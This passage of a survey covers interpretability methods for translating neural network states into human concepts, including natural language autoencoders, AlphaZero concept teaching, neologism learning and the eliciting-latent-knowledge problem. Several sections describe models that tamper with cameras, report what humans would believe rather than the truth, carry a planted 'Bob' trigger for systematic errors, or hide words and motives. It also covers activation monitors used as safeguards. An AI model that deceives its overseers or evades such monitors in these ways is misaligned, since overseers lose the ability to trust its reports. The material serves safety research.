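| What the user does | Inspect, steer, edit | Inspect and steer |
| Which part of the network | Activations, components, circuits, parameters | Activations |
| What that part represents | A concept, a computation, information about the user, a behaviour | Information about the user |
| What it is for | Understanding the mechanism, making sense of a subject, supporting decisions, auditing, control | Control and auditing |

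Huang and colleagues placed eleven existing interfaces in this scheme and concluded that most serve expert auditors. Only three, TalkTuner and two versions of Neural Transparency, were for everyday users. Neural Transparency predicts a custom chatbot's traits and shows them as a chart. In Huang and colleagues' table, however, only two of the other eight interfaces have auditing as a purpose. The remaining six help technical users understand a network, explore its concepts or control its output.

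None of the eleven interfaces turns activations into sentences, although Anthropic and the platform Neuronpedia have put a demonstration of NLAs online. The paper's own proposals for ordinary users are untested. One, called Latent Mirror, would let someone ask why an assistant keeps suggesting low-salt recipes, find that it had inferred an illness from a symptom mentioned once, and remove the inference. If the explanation were a confabulation, the user would be correcting an inference the assistant never made. Huang and colleagues also warn that sentences about what a model "believes" or "wants" encourage people to see intentions in statistical structure.

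The computation required is another obstacle to everyday use. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens to explain a single activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduce the computation by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens before explaining them. Averaging helped to expose records that a model had invented after a tool failed, because signs of the invention appeared throughout the passage. But it made secret words harder to find, because they showed up mostly at the start of the reply.

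The need for such tools is growing because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. On 3 December 2026, his team at Anthropic announced that it was prioritising safety work expected to produce results within 18 months, including monitors that read activations directly. Some of the company's working monitors already build on translating activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

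## Concepts that only the human or only the machine has

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders describe a network's state in ordinary words, so they depend on people having words for what the network represents. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) uses H for the set of concepts people have and M for the set a machine has. The methods described so far mostly work for concepts in both sets. Outside that overlap, the system has to notice when a person uses a concept it lacks, and people have to learn from the machine the concepts that only it has.

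### "Why not my plan?"

When an agent in the key-and-door task goes to fetch the key, a user may ask why it didn't walk straight to the door and open it. *Bridging the Gap: Providing Post-Hoc Symbolic Explanations* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that answers such questions in the user's own concepts. The agent's model of the task can be a neural network or a simulator that the user cannot read. The system needs only a classifier for each concept and a way to try out actions in the model.

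It begins by running the user's plan in the model. If an action fails, the system looks for a missing precondition, a concept that has to be true for the action to work:

1. List every concept that is absent from the state where the action failed.
2. Take random walks from states in the two plans, and collect states where the same action works.
3. If a listed concept is absent from one of these states, delete it, because the action evidently doesn't need it.
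4. Report a concept that remains. If none remains, report that the vocabulary is incomplete.

The random walks stay close to the two plans because the explanation only has to be right for the situation the user asked about.

If the user's plan works but costs more than the agent's, the system looks for statements such as "attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500". It estimates each minimum from the lowest cost it has seen for that action in states where the concept holds. It starts with one concept per action and allows more until the minimums add up to more than the cost of the agent's plan. If they never do, the vocabulary is again incomplete.

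### A learner without the concept "locked"

Suppose some doors in the task are locked, others are closed but unlocked, and the list has no concept for the difference. The user's plan fails when the agent toggles a locked yellow door without a key while lava is in view. The listed concepts "has key", "blue door" and "no lava in view" are all absent from that state. The system then samples states where toggling works.

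| State where toggling works | Concept deleted | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|
| Locked yellow door, has key, no lava in view | Blue door | Has key, no lava in view |
| Unlocked blue door, no key, no lava in view | Has key | No lava in view |
| Unlocked yellow door, no key, lava in view | No lava in view | None |

If the search stops after two samples, the system will report to the user that toggling failed because lava was in view. The third sample shows that a concept is missing. All three concepts have the same values in it as in the state where toggling failed, so no combination of them can explain why the outcomes differ. Once someone adds "locked", the system can form the compound concept "has key or door not locked", which is false in the failed state and true in all the others.

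Classifier errors can trigger the same signal even when the vocabulary is complete. If a classifier misses a true precondition 1% of the time, the probability that it does so at least once in 100 sampled states is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, and a single miss makes the search delete that precondition. Sreedharan and colleagues saw some of their less accurate classifiers empty the list in this way. Their final version therefore estimates the probability that each concept is the precondition, accounting for the classifier's error rate, and deletes a concept only when that probability falls below 0.01.

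If the classifier makes no errors, finding a concept in a state where the action works multiplies the odds that the concept is a precondition by 1/p, where p is the share of all states that contain it. One such state raises the odds tenfold if p is 0.1, but by only about 2 percent if p is 0.98, because such a common concept would probably have been there anyway.

### Tests of the explanations

The researchers tested the system on the platform game Montezuma's Revenge and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In one modified version of Sokoban, a switch had to be on before the box would move. In another, pushing carried a penalty of 10 instead of 1 when the switch was off or the player stood on certain squares. The researchers chose the concepts for Montezuma's Revenge themselves. For Sokoban, 13 students played the game and listed concepts they thought were relevant, and the researchers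 trained classifiers for 18 concepts in one version and 32 in another. The classifiers averaged more than 99 percent accuracy.

The system found the right explanation every time. Its confidence was above 0.99 for the Sokoban costs but only about 0.5 for three of the four questions about Montezuma's Revenge, where the preconditions were very common concepts such as not being on a rope. The right concept was on the list in every test, so these results don't show how reliably the system detects a missing concept.

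In a user study, 19 of 20 students preferred an explanation that named the missing precondition to one that only pointed out the failed action. For explanations of costs, the paper reports in one place that 16 of 20 preferred the version with concepts, and in another that 14 did. A split of 14 to 6 could plausibly be chance. Participants rated the explanations they chose between 3.2 and 3.5 out of 5 for completeness.

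Another group of students tried to solve the Sokoban puzzle with the switch. Whenever they attempted a forbidden push, 23 of them read which concept was missing, while 25 saw a saliency map, a picture highlighting the areas that mattered to a trained agent. Those who read the concept finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for the others. The map highlighted the switch but couldn't show that it had to be on.

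### Leaving room for a concept that is not on the list

A system that interprets demonstrations has a harder task, because it often can't run experiments to find out what the person meant. Suppose a person fetches the key before going to locked doors but walks straight to unlocked ones. If the first four demonstrations happen to involve locked yellow doors and unlocked blue ones, a learner without the concept "locked" could conclude that yellow doors need a key.

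This is why Kambhampati and colleagues want such systems to keep some uncertainty about every conclusion. For example, the learner could start with a probability of 0.9 for the colour rule and 0.1 for "something not on my list". Each demonstration that fits the colour rule might have probability 0.99 under that rule and 0.5 under the alternative, while one that contradicts it might have probability 0.01 under the rule and 0.5 under the alternative.

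| Demonstrations so far | Colour rule | Something not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Four that fit the colour rule | 99% | 1% |
| Then one unlocked yellow door | 73% | 27% |
| Then another unlocked yellow door | 5% | 95% |

Without the alternative, the learner would assign the colour rule a probability of 100 percent whatever the person did, because that rule would be its only hypothesis.

The system then has to obtain the missing concept. It can ask the user, but an open question may elicit many irrelevant concepts. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest highlighting the parts of the scene that seem to matter, asking for concepts related to them, and testing each new concept the same way as the old ones. Highlighting the door would help here, but it would not by itself show whether the relevant concept is the door's lock or its colour.

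When a machine outperforms people, the missing concept may be one that no user can supply. Kambhampati and colleagues propose using methods from tutoring software so that the machine could teach people the concept. Researchers have come closest to trying this in chess.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in its network. They used positions from human games to fit linear probes to each layer at many points during training. The concepts included 116 that the researchers programmed themselves and parts of the evaluation function of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written in ideas such as king safety.

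The probes could detect many of these concepts in the trained network, including whether a player was in check or faced checkmate on the next move. They did much worse on the raw input and on an untrained network, so AlphaZero had learned these concepts in training. The concepts often appeared quite suddenly, around step 32,000 of the million training steps. AlphaZero's relative values for the pieces also came close to those beginners learn.

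The match was incomplete, though. As AlphaZero became stronger, its representation first grew more similar to Stockfish's measure of threats, then less similar. When the researchers broke down the activations of later layers into recurring patterns without using human labels, they could not explain most of the patterns. The unexplained patterns may include concepts that people lack, or known concepts in a form that linear probes miss.

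A difference from human play is also not necessarily a discovery, because AlphaZero can develop a strong preference between moves that may be equally good. In one well-known opening, Black has two replies that many experts consider equally good. Two training runs of AlphaZero gave one reply a probability of around 90 percent, and two other runs gave the other about the same probability.

### Extracting concepts that human games lack

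Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts in AlphaZero without naming them first. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, guided by its network. The researchers assumed that when it clearly prefers one continuation to another, a concept accounts for the choice. They looked for a vector v with few non-zero entries such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ is the network's activation t moves into the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in a rejected one. This resembles the search for a concept activation vector, except that AlphaZero's preferences take the place of human labels. For concepts that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about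 the best move.

Most of the resulting vectors represented something familiar or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice.

To test whether each concept was teachable, they collected other positions in which its vector distinguished the preferred continuation from the rejected ones. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. A concept passed if this training improved the test results more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. The filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

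To test for novelty, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. At one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from human games 7,857, although the human positions were slightly more varied as input. The researchers kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed its vector more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This removed another 27.1 percent, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

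The novelty filter compares games rather than players' knowledge. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely have a chance to use it against human opponents.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles then tried to learn some of these concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, identifies them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four concepts. They solved four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and then solved new ones. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

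| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which tempted the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, so AlphaZero could give up its queen a few moves later and still stand better. The same sacrifice would have lost the game if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's analysis and two of four afterwards.

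Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. For one concept, which involved valuing space over material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected it in a later one because it seemed to let the opponent stay ahead in material.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but applying the usual formula to the published counts gives at least 0.3. The gain is therefore less certain than the paper suggests, though probably not due to chance alone.

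It is also unclear what the players learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's analysis may have encouraged the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general, although they think players this experienced are less susceptible to this. The study, which they call a proof of concept, had no comparison group. Testing the players on concepts they had not studied would have shown how much of the improvement was specific to the concepts they had studied.

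The grandmasters also came away without a description of any concept. The method produces a vector and a set of examples, and the researchers could describe the ideas only roughly, for instance as piece manoeuvres that span the board. They note that describing a new concept in ordinary language will make it sound like familiar ones.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose giving such concepts new words. They accept that a long enough description in existing words might work, but argue that it would be cumbersome. If people had no word for "house" and had to describe one each time, they could not easily form words like "houseboat". A new word would also remind researchers that a machine's concept may differ from the human one it resembles. For example, a neuron that responds to positive reviews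 may not track what people mean by "sentiment".

Their method adds one word, w, with its own embedding E_w, to a language model's vocabulary. The training data consist of prompts x that contain the word, each with a preferred answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r. Training minimises

E[ℒ(x, y_c, y_r)]

by changing only E_w, where ℒ is a loss that falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. All the model's other weights stay fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent from the prompt. Users can also combine the word with ordinary language, as in "give me a w answer, but keep it short".

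The researchers tried this with Google's Gemma. Two of their words taught the model a human concept.

- *Length.* A new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is at least 600 words". Gemma never met the length requirement in the test prompts with the ordinary word, but often did with the new one.
- *Variety.* Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including the right number. Random guessing reaches 69 percent after ten guesses. A new word trained to produce varied answers greatly improved Gemma's chances.

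The researchers meant a third word, "w", to convey a concept from the machine to people. Gemma answered each prompt several times and scored its own answers. Training used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, so "w" came to stand for what Gemma itself rates as good. When the researchers asked for an "extremely w" answer, Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not w". The training data had not included "not w", so the model had combined the new word with ordinary grammar by itself.

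### Using a word without understanding it

A person can use such a word to get a certain kind of answer without knowing what it means. Hewitt and colleagues concede that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. They also say that new words do not settle whether an explanation reflects what the model represents. They count a word as a success if it lets people communicate something useful, and control is the easiest form of success to measure. Some of the grandmasters, by contrast, could apparently apply a concept that had no name.

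People can learn something about a word's meaning by experimenting with it. When a request for a tiramisu recipe included "extremely not w", Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. This fits the low scores it often gave its own refusals, and a user could discover that preference from the word alone. But each experiment reveals only one aspect of the concept, and the user has to think of the experiment first.

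*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) has a model explain the new words it has learned. The researchers ask it open-ended questions, such as what kinds of answers a word describes, and another model summarises its replies. For a word trained to produce wrong answers, the summary correctly described the answers as incorrect, although the word's embedding had started as a copy of the one for "single". New words also worked better than examples in the prompt for getting answers with several properties at once, such as being short and containing numbers.

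Anyone can test such a description by substituting it for the new word in the prompt and checking whether the model behaves the same way. However, people already have the concept "gives incorrect answers". It is harder to know what a good description would look like for a concept like AlphaZero's, which its discoverers could describe only roughly.

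## How to tell whether a translation is faithful

People can judge a word such as Hewitt and colleagues' "w" by whether it changes the model's answers in a useful way. A sentence that reports what a network's state contains needs a stricter test, because a fluent and plausible sentence can still be wrong. Such a test is hard to design because there is no correct English version of the state to compare the sentence with.

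### The same belief in the listener

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) treat two messages as having the same meaning if they leave a listener with the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. They trained pairs of agents to cooperate in simple games by sending each other vectors of 64 numbers, called neuralese, and had people play the same games in English. Nobody speaks both languages, so there were no paired examples to learn from or to check a translation against. But a listener who knows how often speakers send each message in each situation can infer the speaker's likely situation from a message, whether it is a vector or an English sentence.

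Let x_a be the speaker's situation, x_b what the listener can see, and z a message. The listener's belief is β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b), and the cost of translating z as z′ is

q(z, z′) = E[D_KL(β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b))],

averaged over the situations in which speakers are likely to use both. D_KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p log(p/p′) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two beliefs are identical and grows as they differ.

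Suppose an agent's message implies that the door is locked with probability 0.9 and unlocked with probability 0.1. "The door is probably locked" might leave a listener at 0.8 and 0.2, and "there is a door" at 0.5 and 0.5. The costs, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), are

0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368.

The first sentence is the better translation. "The door is certainly locked" would receive an infinite penalty, because it rules out an unlocked door, which the message leaves possible.

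Another option is to pick the sentence that gets the listener to act correctly, but such a sentence can be false. In one of Andreas and colleagues' examples, the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of a hexagon, and the only available words are "few" and "many", for the number of sides. "Few" happens to make the listener pull the right lever, although a hexagon belongs with the many-sided shapes. Matching beliefs selects "many", and it also limits how much reward the listener can lose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the listener chooses the best action given their beliefs, a translation with belief mismatch D loses at most √(2D) of expected reward. This limit is 0.27 for "the door is probably locked", though the real loss would often be zero, since a listener who is 80 percent sure would usually fetch the key too.

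The experiments used two games where the listener had to pick the right colour or bird from a pair, and a driving game where two cars in fog had to avoid each other. The table, from *Translating Neuralese*, shows how often a listener identified the speaker's situation from an English translation of the agent's message. "Most frequent" is the phrase people used most often in the situations where the agent sent that message.

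| Game | Random phrase | Most frequent | Same belief | Human speaker, no translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 50% | 72% | 86% | 83% |
| Birds | 50% | 57% | 75% | 77% |
| Driving | 50% | 45% | 57% | 77% |

The listener was a statistical model of human players that agreed with real people 77 to 83 percent of the time. Translating by matching beliefs clearly worked for colours and birds, but did only slightly better than chance in the driving game, where messages depended on position, direction and destination.

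The method needs a list of possible situations and a record of which messages the agent sends in each. It also recovers only what a message reveals about the situation. If lava always lay behind yellow doors, a message about lava and a message about yellow doors would produce the same beliefs, and the criterion could not distinguish them.

### When nobody can check the situation

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed a harder version of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). A network called the predictor forecasts what security cameras guarding a diamond will show after each possible plan, and a program picks the plan whose forecast looks best. Some plans tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks fine. To forecast that footage, the predictor may have to represent the tampering. The researchers want to train a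 second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

People can supply labelled answers for ordinary cases, but two different reporters fit those answers equally well. A direct translator reports what the predictor's state implies about the diamond, while a human simulator infers and reports what a person watching the footage would believe.

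| What happens | Footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph over the lens | Diamond | No | Yes |

They differ only in the last row, which people can't label reliably. If people label it anyway, they will write "yes", and training will favour the simulator. The problem resembles a reasoning shortcut, except that more labels of the same kind make it worse.

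ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") models the predictor and the person as two Bayesian networks that describe the same world with different variables. Translating between them is hardest when the variables barely correspond, for instance if the predictor tracks the scene in a form that has no variable for "diamond". ARC looked for a method that would work even then, by having one side propose training methods and the other invent cases in which they fail. A counterexample shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but the method might still work on a real network.

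| Proposed remedy | Why it might help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Give the labellers more sensors or help from AI | They would recognise more tampering | The simulator copies the better-informed labellers, including their remaining mistakes |
| Prefer simple reporters | Simulating a person is complicated | Translating an unfamiliar model may be more complicated still |
| Prefer fast reporters | The predictor has already done the reasoning that the simulator repeats | The simulator may save more time by cutting corners elsewhere |
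| Reward answers that depend on the predictor's state | The simulator needs little beyond the predicted footage | The reporter may use the rest of the state as a source of random numbers |

According to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the prizes, the remedy based on speed is promising only if the training questions require difficult inference and direct translation is a better way to save time than any other change to the simulator.

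ARC's *ELK prize results* explains the failure in the last row. Suppose a person who sees the diamond on screen would be 95 percent sure that it is there. A reporter could answer "no" in 5 percent of such cases, using arbitrary digits in the predictor's state to select them. Its answers would vary with the state, as the remedy requires, but the "no" answers would be unrelated to actual thefts. ARC received 197 proposals in early 2022 and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. It has since worked on a mathematical theory of estimating quantities without a full proof, which it hopes will also help with this problem.

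### Experiments on latent knowledge

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find a model's knowledge without labels. Their method searches for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1, as probabilities of truth should. The next year, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that many other properties also meet this condition. When a prompt included a character's opinion, the method could find that opinion instead of the truth, since a character who believes a statement usually disbelieves its negation.

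Supervised probes have done better. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes fitted to activations from prompts without "Bob" often gave the right answer when the model gave the wrong one. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between the model's truthful and untruthful performance, and 75 percent on questions harder than those used to fit the probe.

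A direct translator can therefore win in practice, at least when the truth lies along a simple direction. However, the researchers had chosen the rules behind Bob's mistakes and knew every correct answer. Also in 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues built text versions of the camera problem, in which a model had to tell whether several measurements were all genuine or had been faked. Their methods beat simple baselines on most datasets but fell short of the best possible score. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders have since recovered hidden words and motives as free text, but again only ones that researchers had planted.

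### Natural latents

Direct translation is possible only if the network's state determines the human concept in the first place. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when this must be so. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different internal variables, or latents. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

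- *Mediation.* Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy.* Either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H measures the remaining uncertainty.

Let X₁ and X₂ be photographs of the left and right halves of a door. The door's colour is a natural latent because each photograph shows it and, once the colour is known, the scratches on one half give no information about the other. A scratch on the left half is not a natural latent, because X₂ doesn't show it.

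If a person's concept is natural, the theorem guarantees that it is a function of any latents the other agent uses, as long as those latents also satisfy mediation. Everything that connects the two halves has to pass through the latents, and the colour is part of that connection because it can be read from either half. Conversely, a concept that can be recovered from every possible choice of latents must be recoverable from each half alone, because the other agent could use the whole left photograph, or the whole right one, as its latent.

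The result is robust to small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The two batches usually have the same majority, and knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first batch's majority. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

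Many pairs of observations have no interesting natural latent, because the two must be independent once you know some fact that either one reveals. The agents must also make the same predictions, at least about those observations. If a model predicts tampering, its predictions about the tampered cameras will differ from people's, so the guarantee doesn't hold in the case that worries ARC most. Even if a function from the network's latents to "colour" exists, we may not know where to look for it or how complicated it is.

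### Whether networks converge on one representation

Other researchers look for shared concepts by comparing trained networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they liken to Plato's ideal forms. Part of their evidence is that image models and language models become more alike as both get larger.

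One measure uses 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, an image model finds the ten most similar pictures, and a language model finds the ten captions most similar to that picture's caption. The score is the share of the ten that appear on both lists, so three matches give a score of 0.3.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that size alone can inflate such comparisons. Wide layers produce chance similarities when there are few samples, and deep networks offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. They therefore shuffled the captions many times, found the score τ that shuffled data rarely exceeded, and rescaled each real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ). A score of 0.40 with τ = 0.25 becomes 0.20. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86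 to 0.45 on linear centred kernel alignment, which compares all the similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 on the shared-neighbours measure.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the shared neighbours are misleading in such a small collection. With 1,024 items, two models may agree because nothing closer is available. With 15 million items, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in image and language models fell from 13.5 to 0.8 percent. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept an overlap of 35 to 62 percent in similarly large collections. Agreement between image and language models remained stable when the neighbourhood always covered the nearest 1 percent of the collection. The two kinds of model thus share broad categories but rank the items within them differently. For a photograph of a car, an image model might match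 cars in the same pose, while a language model matches captions about the same make. More detailed captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words.

A third paper, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), traces part of the disagreement to the measures. The researchers linked all the items in each network's representation by the shortest possible tree and counted the links that two networks shared. This overlap generally rose with model size even after Gröger and colleagues' correction, so the convergence is not limited to small neighbourhoods. Most of the trend disappeared when the shared links also had to be similar in length.

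In these studies, networks increasingly group the same things together, but the distances between things match much less well, and the match between pictures and text weakens for fine distinctions. A translator can therefore expect to find something close to "door" in most capable networks, but an unusual distinction in one network may have no counterpart in another. The studies compare networks with one another, however, and people may differ from all of them.

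### Concepts as ingredients of an activation

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to derive the link between a language model's activations and human concepts from how the model learns. They assume that hidden concepts z₁, z₂, … such as tense, topic or sentiment generate all text, and that the model predicts the next token as well as possible. Under three conditions, its final representation of a text x is approximately

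f(x) ≈ A[log p(z₁ | x); log p(z₂ | x); …] + b,

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The activation is then a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of the concepts, given the text. The conditions are that the vocabulary is varied enough, that the text leaves almost no doubt about its concepts, and that changing the next token changes the probabilities of the concepts only slightly.

The formula suggests a change to sparse autoencoders. They treat 0 as "absent", but a log-probability of 0 means that a concept is certainly present, and a concept with a probability of only 1 percent has a log-probability of about −4.6. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the penalty for too many active concepts to the probabilities instead of the log-probabilities.

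They tested the method on 27 concepts, each with pairs of texts that differed only in that concept. The features it found correlated at roughly 0.70 to 0.80 with the output of classifiers trained on those pairs, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. On 113 classification datasets with few training examples, the differences were not statistically significant.

The theorem assumes that human-interpretable concepts generate the text, so it does not show that a network's concepts are human ones. It also doesn't give a unique solution. If u₁ and u₂ are the log-probabilities of "locked" and "has key", a different matrix gives the same activations from u₁ + u₂ and u₁ − u₂. The preference for few active concepts is meant to select the right pair, but several solutions may fit about equally well. The theorem also requires the text to determine its concepts, which excludes the camera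 problem, where the crucial fact is missing from what people see.

### Whether neurons already match human concepts

Nick Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes the assumption behind these methods that a network's activations must be unmixed before they make sense. He examined neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By his estimate, roughly 90 percent of these half-neurons have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

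Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. He argues that many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things developed from one idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also revisited an image model that had helped persuade researchers that networks pack unrelated concepts together. After ordinary improvements to its architecture, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

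Cammarata's percentage depends on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what counts as one job, and he warns against treating it as precise. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

Even if Cammarata is right, a readable neuron need not match a human concept. People can understand the connection between "iy" and "do it yourself" once they see it, but no ordinary word covers both. The label "do-it-yourself projects" fits the neuron's strongest activations but not some of the others.

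### Testing a translation in practice

Since no theory guarantees a correct translation, researchers test translations by their consequences.

| Test | Method | What success supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Use the translation to forecast what the network will do | The translation contains relevant information | The translator may have guessed it from the input |
| Intervention | Change the activation to fit an edited translation | The changed part affects behaviour | The edit may have changed something else as well |
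| Planted knowledge | Train a known fact into the network and look for it | The translator can find facts of this kind | Facts from ordinary training may take another form |

*Prediction* is most informative when rival translations imply different behaviour. Suppose an agent fetches the key, which fits both "the door needs a key" and "keys are worth collecting". If the door is already open, the agent might walk past the key with probability 0.9 under the first translation and 0.05 under the second. If the two translations started out equally likely, seeing the agent walk past once would raise the probability of the first to about 95 percent. A fair test also needs a comparison with someone who sees only the grid, because they might make the same prediction without the activation. The human simulator would pass every prediction test whose answers people can check for themselves.

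Unlike prediction, *intervention* can show that the network uses the information. Researchers edit the information inside the network, compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size, and check that unrelated behaviour stays the same. But in 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that an edit can have the expected effect by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. An edit that has no effect is also inconclusive, since the network may hold the same information in several places. Attempts to steer networks through edited explanations have worked only some of the time.

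*Planted knowledge* provides a known correct answer, which the other tests lack, so it can reveal both confabulations and omissions. It may also make the task too easy or too unusual. A model trained intensively on one secret word may represent it far more prominently than a fact it picked up in passing, and the way Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles were trained made them worse at naming a word.

The experiments with Bob and with faked measurements come closest to ARC's problem, because the researchers knew the truth but could withhold it from the probe or the labels. Researchers can make such tests harder by hiding more from the labellers, but they cannot build a test around a fact that no person knows or could understand, because nobody could check the answers.
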